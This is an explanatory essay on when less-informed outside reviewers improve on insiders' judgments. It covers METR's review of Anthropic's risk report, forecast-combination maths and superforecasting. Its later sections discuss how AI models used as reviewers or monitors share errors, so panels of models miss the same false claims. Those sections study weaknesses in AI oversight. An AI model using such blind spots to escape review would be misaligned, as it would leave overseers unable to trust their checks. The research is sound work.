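# When less-informed independent analysts improve on insiders' judgments

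## What is being compared when an outsider is set against an insider?

Many important judgments come from people with privileged access to the facts. A company estimates the risks of its own product, an intelligence service interprets its own secret files, and a firm's managers forecast next year's profit. Outsiders often check these judgments and sometimes improve on them, even though they usually know less than the insiders. Evidence about when this happens comes from forecasting, intelligence analysis, finance, auditing and peer review, and it now bears on how much weight to give AI companies' safety claims.

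In a small example from 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, asked 16 of its technical staff whether its most capable model at the time could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) summarised their answers: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, then reviewed the argument. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that one of the 16 never directly answered the question. METR knew this only because Anthropic, the insider, had mentioned it in correspondence, but METR, the outsider, saw that it didn't fit the summary.

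An *insider* is a person or body that makes a judgment with privileged access to the relevant facts. An *independent analyst* judges the same question without being employed, paid or directed by the insider. The *information disadvantage* is the set of relevant facts that the insider has and the analyst lacks. METR's disadvantage was smaller than a newspaper reader's because it saw the survey questions and an unpublished supplement, but it had only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with five of the respondents. METR also had its own evidence from testing Claude models. An analyst can have a large information disadvantage and still know things that the insider's argument leaves out.

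### Independence comes in parts

People tend to think first of the difference in pay. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, says that Apollo generally charges clients fair market value, provided that the fee never depends on the findings. Apollo staff with a financial interest in an organisation do not take part in its evaluation.

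It isn't obvious which arrangement leaves the evaluator freer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, warns that an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still believe that future work or continued access depends on it. A nonprofit that relies on free access presumably has some of the same worry.

Many companies have internal audit teams with some distance from the people who build the product, but Brundage and colleagues don't count these as independent. Outsiders can also have ties to a company, because many AI experts hold shares in the companies they would be auditing. Excluding all of them might leave too few qualified auditors, so Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else involved disclose what they hold.

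An outsider can be financially independent of an insider and still need its permission to publish, as METR did with Anthropic. Their agreement gave Anthropic a *redaction right*, which let it remove sensitive material from the review, and a general *veto*, which let it stop publication altogether. Anthropic used neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people could at least have noticed if a veto had kept it from appearing. These terms vary by project. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an industry-wide assessment, had no right to approve its publication.

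Social ties and shared methods are harder to see on paper. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's head, has written that METR competes with AI companies for staff. Hiring from the same pool is a sensible way to get expertise, but it also makes evaluator and company more likely to share a view of which dangers are plausible, regardless of their contracts. Shared methods raise a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and criteria for success, because an auditor who merely validates the company's chosen test will inherit that test's flaws, even if the auditor is financially independent.

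### Replacing, combining and correcting

There are three quite different things that an outsider can do with an insider's judgment:

- *Replace* it. A decision-maker drops the company's estimate and uses the outsider's. This makes sense only if the outsider's errors are smaller on questions of that kind.
- Be *combined* with it. The decision-maker uses both, for instance by averaging them. The outsider can be the worse judge of the two and still help, under conditions that have an exact mathematical form.
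- *Correct* it. The outsider finds a fault in the reasoning and somebody repairs it. The outsider needn't have an estimate at all.

People often shift between claiming that outsiders should replace insiders, that they can find errors in insiders' arguments, and that the two groups' judgments should be combined. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. A forecasting tournament can show that outsiders beat insiders, which supports replacement, but a forecaster with the better number may not know what is wrong with the insider's argument. A peer reviewer who spots a statistical mistake may be unable to say what the right answer is. To justify combining judgments, one needs to know both how accurate each judge is alone and whether they go wrong on the same questions.

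METR corrected the insiders' work on the staff survey. It sorted its disagreements by severity and labeled none of them "critical", the term it kept for any that would probably change the report's key conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this and relied substantially on outside evidence. The review therefore clearly improved the argument, but it is much less clear that it improved the estimate of the risk.

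Outside review also has a purpose that has little to do with accuracy. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists confirming a company's claims among the uses of third-party assessment, along with methodological independence and extra expertise. Confirmation can give readers good reason to trust an estimate without changing it. Much of Brundage and colleagues' case for audits is also about trust, because they argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work. That may be reason enough to pay for an audit, but evidence that audits increase trust doesn't show whether auditors' judgments are more accurate.

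### Why knowing less might not be fatal

Outsiders may succeed because they start from different assumptions. A *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before considering the evidence at hand. Suppose two people see a test result that is four times as likely if an AI model is dangerous as if it is safe. The person who started with a 10% probability of danger should end up at about 31%, while the person who started at 50% should end up at 80%. They disagree even though neither has private information or a motive to distort the answer. If everyone inside a company shares a bad prior, an outsider with a better one can reach a more accurate conclusion from less evidence.

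Incentives are another candidate. A company that wants to release a product has reasons to read ambiguous evidence kindly, and an outsider whose income and career don't depend on the release lacks those reasons. (The outsider may have others. Critics get attention for finding problems.)

The remaining explanation is that the two judges make different errors. *Error correlation*, written ρ, is the degree to which two judges are wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Averaging their judgments cancels some of the errors when ρ is close to 0, but few when it is close to 1, because the second judge mostly repeats the first one's mistakes.

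These explanations overlap, because low error correlation is a statistical pattern that either different priors or different incentives can produce. Different data, a different method or chance can also produce it. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Moving the same people to an outside firm and paying them another way helps if incentives are distorting their judgment, but achieves very little if the problem is a prior that the whole profession shares.

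### Bias, noise and the Brier score

Call the gap between an estimate and the truth the error. *Bias* is the part of the error that leans the same way on average, and *noise* is scatter that has nothing to do with the truth. An analyst who overestimates profits quarter after quarter is biased. One who is far too high in spring and far too low in autumn, for no good reason, is noisy. The usual overall measure is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared gaps, which splits neatly:

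$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of the error}$$

An analyst whose errors average +6 with a standard deviation of 8 has a mean squared error of 36 + 64 = 100. A second analyst with no bias and a standard deviation of 10 also has a mean squared error of 100. Although their scores are equal, averaging many analysts like the second would remove most of the error, while averaging many like the first would still leave the estimate 6 too high. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) draws on research into combining forecasts to make the general point that taking the mean reduces noise but doesn't necessarily reduce bias or add information.

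Accuracy also depends on information, which is separate from bias and noise. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average has no bias and no noise, but misses everything that varies from case to case. Researchers sometimes split accuracy into bias, information and noise. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does this for versions of an AI forecaster trained with different rewards. Information contributed most to one version's improvement, while another version stood out for reducing bias. For people, the natural guess is that insiders do better because they have more information, and that when outsiders do better, it is because they have less bias or noise.

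When the estimate is a probability, the mean squared error is called the *Brier score*. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an analyst who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if the candidate loses. Lower is better, and the scores are informative only when averaged over many forecasts. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, as MacKay (2025) notes in *Who has the best probabilities?*, in an introduction to the subject (with the sign flipped, so that higher is better).

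Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's average score under this rule. If the candidate's chance is 70%, saying so scores 0.21 on average, while saying 90% scores a worse 0.25, the same as saying 50%. Statisticians call a score *proper* when, as here, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

*Calibration* is a narrower idea. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other number they use. This is a good thing to have, but it is possible to be calibrated and nearly useless. MacKay sets out a standard way to split the Brier score that makes this visible. In the lower-is-better form it reads:

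$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{miscalibration}$$

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. A forecaster's score improves with resolution, which is how well they separate likely cases from unlikely ones, and worsens with miscalibration, which is how far their probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

To see how the terms trade off, suppose it rains on 10 days out of 100. An outsider who knows only this says 10% every day, is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.09. An insider with a radar can identify 80 days that will certainly be dry, and says 0% for those. Rain falls on half of the other 20. If the insider says 50% for those 20 days, the overall score is 0.05, much better than the outsider's. If the insider says 100% for them, the score is 0.10, worse than the outsider's, because overconfidence adds 0.05 to the score, more than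 the 0.04 reduction the radar made possible.

The same example shows why the insider and the outsider need to answer the same questions. A score of 0.09 takes no skill where it rarely rains but would be impressive where it rains every other day. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments in which events happen at different rates.

### Where scoring stops working

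Elections and company earnings suit this kind of comparison well because the outcome is known on a set date, there is seldom much dispute about it, and there are many cases. With thousands of earnings forecasts, researchers can measure even a modest bias that they couldn't detect from one company's results in one quarter. *Experts' earning forecasts*, an older study of stock analysts, found a bias of around 10% only a month before companies announced their results. The bias was strong in the early 1990s, nearly vanished between 1993 and 1995, and grew again during the internet bubble.

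Rare catastrophes have none of these advantages. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, explains that a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is never simply right or wrong. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many cases, and rare events supply few. Suppose an insider puts the chance of some disaster at 1 in 1,000, an outsider puts it at 1 in 100, and the outsider is exactly right. Over 100 independent cases, there is a 37% chance that no disaster happens and the insider gets the better score. Most catastrophes that people worry about provide far fewer than 100 independent cases. Earthquake researchers do have large numbers of cases, and they need them. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) uses between 2,000 and 20,000 cases to examine whether scores can distinguish between forecasts of events with a probability of 0.001.

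The Brier score also penalizes complacency too lightly. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) gives the example of an event that truly has a 1-in-10 chance each day. A forecaster who always says 0 gets a better expected score than one who always says 1 in 4, despite calling a fairly common event impossible. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, similarly object that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate. The logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is harsher, because anyone who said 0 gets an infinite penalty, but only if the event occurs.

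Waiting for a disaster and then asking who predicted it is even worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if people assess forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy. This is a reason to be a bit wary of famous stories about the lone outsider who warned of a crash, since nobody collects the warnings about crashes that never happened.

Calibration on ordinary questions doesn't carry over well to rare events, according to the earlier research that *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reviews, so a person's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that their forecasts of rare events can be trusted. Forecasting tournaments had also not yet been able to assess accuracy on low-probability questions about long-run risks. *ForecastBench-Sim* gets around the problem by asking AI models about simulated game worlds, which, unlike the real world, researchers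 can replay from a saved state.

Corrections are easier to check. METR did not have to wait for a catastrophe or a long run of forecasts to establish that fifteen people, not sixteen, had answered the survey question. No score can currently measure how much closer that correction brought anyone's estimate to the true level of risk.

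## How can a less accurate judgment improve a more accurate one?

Sometimes it can't. Suppose an insider and an outsider both estimate how much of a pollutant is in a lake. The insider has results from nine water samples, and the outsider has only four of those results. Both start from the same assumptions about lakes, and the insider correctly works out what the nine results imply and reports the answer honestly. Anyone who hears the insider's estimate can then ignore the outsider's, because the insider has already taken those four samples into account.

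The outsider is worthless here because four premises hold:

1. Everything the outsider knows, the insider knows too.
2. The two share a prior.
3. The insider reasons perfectly.
4. The insider reports honestly.

Whenever an outsider's view improves an estimate, at least one of these premises must be false, so anyone proposing an outside review can use them as a checklist. METR had its own test results for Claude models, so the first premise failed when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. People who worry that a company's staff fool themselves doubt the third premise, and people who worry that the company slants its public statements doubt the fourth. A false premise makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an outsider with a different prior may have a worse one.

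Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns two perfect reasoners who share a prior but may have different evidence. If each one's probability for an event is common knowledge (both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on), the two probabilities must be equal. So if a company and its reviewer have talked a question through and still give different probabilities, either their priors differ or at least one of them is reasoning badly or being dishonest, since different evidence alone can't explain the disagreement.

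People can agree on a probability without having shared all their useful evidence. Suppose two people each see a different one of two tossed coins and have to give the probability that the coins match. Both say 50%, but they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw. Similarly, a company and a reviewer who agree about a risk may have evidence that would change both their minds if they pooled it.

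### The best weight on the outsider

Suppose both judges are unbiased. The insider's errors have standard deviation σi, the outsider's have standard deviation σo, and the correlation between them is ρ. A decision-maker puts weight w on the outsider's estimate and 1 − w on the insider's. The error variance of the combination is

$$V(w) = (1-w)^2\sigma_i^2 + w^2\sigma_o^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_i\sigma_o$$

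Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_i^2 - \rho\sigma_i\sigma_o}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_o^2 - 2\rho\sigma_i\sigma_o}$$

Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and concluded that the combination can have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. The best weighted average of an insider's and an outsider's estimates gives the outsider positive weight whenever the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the insider's typical error to the outsider's. An outsider whose typical error is twice the insider's can still help if that correlation is below 0.5.

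In the worthless case, ρ equals σi/σo, which makes the numerator of the weight zero. The outsider's error is the insider's error plus an extra error from the missing evidence. A perfect reasoner's error is uncorrelated with anything that reasoner knows, and the insider knows everything that determines the extra error. The covariance of the insider's and outsider's errors is therefore σi², and dividing it by σiσo gives σi/σo.

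The lake example leads to the same result. If each sample has an error variance of 9, the average of nine samples has a variance of 1 and the average of four has a variance of 2.25, so σi = 1 and σo = 1.5. When the insider's nine samples include all four of the outsider's, ρ is 0.67 and the outsider's estimate gets no weight. If the outsider had collected four fresh samples, ρ would be 0 and the best weight would be 4/13, or 0.31. The error variance would then fall to 0.69, the same as for a single analyst with all 13 samples.

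With the same two judges, the gain shrinks quickly as ρ rises:

| ρ | Best weight on the outsider | Error variance at the best weight | Error variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

The insider alone has an error variance of 1.00, so a plain average does harm in the last two rows. It helps only if ρ is below 0.25. (Above 0.67 the best weight is negative, because the outsider's errors then tend to be exaggerated versions of the insider's. It's hard to imagine anyone acting on this in a risk review.)

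An outsider's judgment can deserve some weight even if the outsider has no private information. In the earlier example, the outsider has seen only four of the insider's nine samples. If the insider makes arithmetic mistakes that add 0.5 to the error variance, the insider's error variance rises to 1.5, which is still lower than the outsider's 2.25. But because the outsider doesn't make the same mistakes, the best weight on the outsider's judgment is now 0.29, and the combined error variance is 1.36, about 10% lower than the insider's alone.

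Combining conclusions can also waste evidence. If the insider and outsider share two of the outsider's four samples, the best combination of their estimates has an error variance of 0.89. An analyst who saw all 11 separate samples would reduce it to 0.82 by counting each sample only once. Reviewers and companies therefore have a reason to exchange evidence where they can, rather than just compare final numbers.

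### Choosing a weight without a track record

The formula needs σi, σo and ρ, and Bates and Granger took their weights from each method's past errors. However, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that simple averages beat more sophisticated weighting schemes in practice. A natural explanation is that people have too few past errors to estimate the weights well. Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that a simple average needs no information about precision or dependence, but that equal weights treat the forecasters as interchangeable. That assumption usually fails for an insider and a much less informed outsider.

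A familiar identity makes averaging look safer than it is, because it guarantees that when members disagree, their average will beat the average member, but not the best one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) give it for forecasts in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*: the squared error of an average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose an insider gives an event 70%, an outsider gives it 40%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.225. The variance is 0.0225, so the averaged forecast of 55% has a squared error of 0.2025. That is better than the members' average of 0.225 but much worse than the insider's 0.09.

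Rare catastrophes leave hardly any past errors from which to estimate the weight, so people have to choose it by judgment. A small weight is safer when the outsider knows less. For the judges in the table, a weight of 0.5 helps only if ρ is below 0.25, but a weight of 0.2 helps whenever ρ is below about 0.56.

### When the insider leans one way

So far neither judge has been biased. If the insider is biased and the outsider isn't, the outsider can be the better judge outright, despite having noisier estimates. This happens when

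$$\sigma_o^2 < \sigma_i^2 + \text{bias}_i^2$$

Suppose an insider has an error variance of 1 and a bias of 1, and an unbiased outsider has σo = 1.4. The insider's mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.00 and the outsider's is 1.96, so a decision-maker who had to choose one should very slightly prefer the outsider.

Averaging the two judgments gives a much smaller error. If the judges' errors are otherwise uncorrelated, the average has a variance of (1 + 1.96)/4 = 0.74. It also has half the insider's bias, which adds 0.25 when squared. The mean squared error is therefore 0.99, about half that of either judge alone. If the outsider has the same bias as the insider, perhaps because they trained in the same field, the average keeps all of the bias and its mean squared error is 1.74. This is still lower than the insider's, but only because some of the noise cancels.

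If everyone knows the size of the bias, they can subtract it without an outsider's help. An outsider is most useful when people suspect a bias but can't measure it, as is usually the case with a company's estimate of its own risks. Whether incentives produce biases of this size is an empirical question.

### Why the tenth judge adds so little

If one outsider helps, it's tempting to ask ten. Suppose k equally accurate judges have errors with variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The average of their estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

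$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that if the correlation between judges' errors is ρ, a group can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent judges, no matter how many join. At ρ = 0.3, ten judges are worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3. Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges, and after that the only way to do much better is to find judges who make different mistakes.

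Whether a group benefits more from accurate members or from members who make different errors depends on its size. In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) modelled groups made up of types, where people of the same type are equally accurate and have more similar errors than people of different types. They found that the most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance with one another should dominate a large group.

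Suppose specialists' errors have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5, while generalists' errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 but correlate at only 0.1. With five people in each group, the specialists' average is slightly better, with an error variance of 0.60 against 0.63. With six, the generalists' average is better, and with twenty its error variance is 0.33, against 0.53 for the specialists. A mixed group could do better than either. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* extends the analysis to biased members and finds that in large groups diversity trades off linearly against accuracy.

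Outside reviews of AI companies usually involve one or two organisations, so they are small groups in this sense. For a company's first outside reviewer, competence probably matters more than an unusual point of view.

### How correlated are human experts?

Experts tend to agree closely. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages it would sell. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Earlier studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They conclude that in many cases consulting many experts isn't worthwhile.

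These numbers can't be used directly in the formulas above, because Broomell and Budescu's model and the *Time* figure concern correlations between estimates, while the formulas use correlations between errors. Two good judges will produce similar estimates because both are close to the truth. If the true values vary across cases with a variance of 4, and two judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, their estimates still correlate at 0.8. So a second opinion can be very useful even when it agrees closely with the first.

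The model is more useful for explaining why experts agree. Each expert's judgment is a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices, plus random error. Experts agree more when they weight the cues similarly and less when their judgments are noisy, but the correlation between the cues matters most. If one doctor relies entirely on a blood test and another entirely on a scan, their estimates correlate as strongly as the two tests do, apart from noise. An outside reviewer who applies a new philosophy to the company's own test results may therefore agree with the company more than either expects.

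A low ρ does little by itself to show that a judgment will help, because noise also lowers correlation. Someone who guesses at random has errors that are nearly independent of everyone else's, but σo is so large that the best weight on their guesses is close to zero.

### Language models share wrong answers

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude, now commonly review other models' work. They are cheap, and a company can easily use several from different developers, but they make many of the same mistakes.

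*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company had more similar errors on average. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company.

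*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models with a different measure, which corrects for accurate models agreeing more often simply because they are right. If the trend continues, the models that people most want as reviewers will also be the most likely to share the reviewed model's blind spots.

Votes by panels of models are less accurate as a result. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so by Clemen and Winkler's formula the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single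 model. On a second set of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Kohli identified the best model using the answers, which somebody choosing a reviewer in advance wouldn't have. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

Weighting worked better in a forecasting study. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) used 160 prediction-market questions to train a simple statistical method for weighting probabilities from 15 models. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination had a better Brier score than any single model. In Kohli's experiment, by contrast, weighting the votes by accuracy hardly helped. The reason may be that a probability carries more information than a vote, but the tasks differ in so many ways that this is a guess.

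Aitchison and colleagues give the clearest example of a weaker judge improving a team. On 113 questions, they tested every possible team of five forecasts drawn from five AI forecasters, with at most three forecasts from any one. Grok 4 was the hardest member of the best team to replace, although it was only third in accuracy on its own. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because the two were nearly interchangeable. These results match the theory's prediction, but the evidence is thin. The researchers, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, picked the best team using the same questions on which they scored it, and gave no confidence intervals.

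A high error correlation can also look worse than it is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and argued that they amount to a single oracle with noise. But the errors on each question are measured against the same outcome, which may be largely unpredictable, and that alone can make them correlate. Two perfectly calibrated forecasters who both say 70% have perfectly correlated errors without either having made a mistake. The less accurate forecast should still get some weight if ρ is below σi/σo. Spiro's two most correlated models had a ρ of 0.82, below the threshold of about 0.96 implied by their reported scores and biases. Once their average biases are removed, the best weighting of the two would have an error variance about 6% lower than the better model's.

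### AI models as outside reviewers

A company could have a rival developer's model check its risk report, and this sounds like independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much a different developer helps. Their measure was false agreement, meaning that both reviewers accept a claim that is false, so nobody raises an objection. If the reviewers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, then

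$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With an error correlation of ρ = 0.36, this would rise to 9.8%, and at ρ = 0.26 it would be 8.2%. Halving each reviewer's error rate while keeping ρ at 0.36 would reduce false agreement much more, to 4.2%.

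The experiment gave similar results. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations and found that pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, false agreement was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Choosing a reviewer from a different family therefore seems to help little, and less than choosing one that is good at spotting false claims.

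Even a reviewer that works differently may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 mistakes that an automated grader made on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Three language models, which are a different kind of grader, repeated those mistakes 56% of the time, about twice the rate expected if the errors were independent.

Unanimous approval from a panel of models is much less trustworthy than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Pairwise correlations can miss this problem. If three judges are each wrong half the time and every pair's errors are uncorrelated, all three might be wrong at once on a quarter of questions, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67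 models and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, over twice the 2.3% that their pairwise correlations implied. Voting can't fix those cases because no model has the right answer. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

A weaker AI reviewer can also underrate a stronger model by marking right answers wrong when it disagrees with them. Kim and colleagues found that judges gave too little credit to models more accurate than themselves for this reason, and too much credit to less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that judges favored models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a more capable model from another family as 67% correct.

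Larger models can improve by training on labels from smaller ones. Goel and colleagues tested this with smaller models that had already been trained on the task. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75% to about 82.5%, exceeding the smaller models' initial 79%. The gains were larger where the two models' initial mistakes differed more. This shows that the larger models gained knowledge they lacked from the smaller ones, but it isn't quite a case of a less accurate judgment improving a more accurate one, because the smaller models were more accurate at the start.

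Anyone using AI reviewers should measure their errors on questions with known answers, then select them for both accuracy and how little their errors overlap. For claims without known answers, Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. The check misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, as they would if they shared a confident mistake about risk.

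Giving reviewers different evidence may also help. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes work in which AI forecasters with separate pieces of evidence avoided herding and revised their views more substantively than forecasters who all saw the same material. This fits the lake example, where fresh samples were far more useful than another look at the old ones.

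Human reviewers could also lose some of their independence if they consult the same models as the company they are reviewing. Spiro looked for signs of this on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched. Once he accounted for forecasters moving toward the truth, he found no clear shift toward the models' views. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so ordinary reviewers could be more easily swayed.

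## How much accuracy does inside information buy?

Extra information can't hurt a perfect reasoner, who knows how much weight it deserves. Real people often gain less from it than they expect. In an unpublished 1973 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic showed eight experienced horse-race handicappers a list of 88 facts from a typical racing form and asked which 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most like to have. He then gave them those facts for 40 past races, without identifying the horses. The handicappers predicted each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts per horse, and stated their confidence each time.

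The handicappers picked the winner about 17% of the time with 5 facts and did no better with 40. But their average confidence rose from just under 20% to just over 30%, so they started out well calibrated and ended up badly overconfident. They got the five facts they considered most important first, so the result doesn't show that facts about horses are useless.

Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) has a similar design. Eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students read about a real man's life in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 five-option multiple-choice questions about his behavior and attitudes.

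| What the judges had read so far | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A brief description | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| His childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| His school and college years | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| His army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

Guessing would have scored 20%. By the end, the judges thought they had answered over half of the questions correctly, when they had answered just over a quarter correctly. They also changed fewer answers at each stage. But Oskamp's study covered only one man's life, and the later instalments may have contained very little that was relevant to the 25 questions.

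Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence*, ran three studies, including one in which football fans predicted the results of college games as they received more statistics. They concluded that accuracy can improve with more information, but confidence increases more. This is milder than the conclusion people often draw from Slovic and Oskamp, that accuracy stays flat. They explain the gap by saying that people don't allow for their limited ability to use the extra information.

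Insiders may therefore be more accurate than outsiders, but their confidence will tend to exaggerate the difference. A decision-maker who weights their judgments by how sure each sounds will rely too much on the insider. People make a related mistake in hindsight when they assume that slightly more information would have prevented an error. *Limits of Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, calls this "one of the great deceits" of official reviews of intelligence failures.

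### Secrecy as a sign of quality

The information added in these experiments was ordinary. An intercepted message that reveals a government's plans could be far more useful than the fortieth statistic about a horse. But people seem to give secret information extra weight regardless of its quality.

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how people judge secret information. In the first, people weighed secret information more heavily than public information when recommending foreign policies. In the other two, people thought government documents were of higher quality when the researchers presented them as secret rather than public. In the third, people also judged others' decisions more favorably if those decisions relied on secret information.

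Some of this may be sensible, since governments spend a lot of money obtaining secrets they expect to be useful. But a secrecy label mostly means that disclosure would do harm, not that the contents are true or relevant. The participants weren't intelligence analysts, and people who read secret reports every day might be more sceptical of them, or less. If analysts do make this mistake, their secret information will improve their forecasts by less than it should, and their readers may also defer to them too much.

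### Did superforecasters beat analysts with classified access?

The best-known claim that outsiders can forecast better than insiders who know more comes from David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in November 2013. He wrote that top forecasters from universities and elsewhere had performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". His source was an unnamed participant in the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock.

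The project had recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament run by IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research. Each year, the project called the top 2% of its forecasters *superforecasters*. As people repeated Ignatius's claim, it became the claim that superforecasters are 30% better than the CIA.

The analysts used a prediction market on the US intelligence agencies' classified network. Participants traded shares that would be worth 100 points if an event happened, so a price of 60 points implied a probability of about 60%. According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, the market opened in 2010, received an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and closed when its funding ran out in 2020.

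Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and three colleagues later compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. The project's best method had a Brier score of about 0.15, 34.7% lower than the analysts' 0.23. This comparison can't be the full source of Ignatius's number, because fewer than 20% of the questions had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point this out and say they don't know what data he used.

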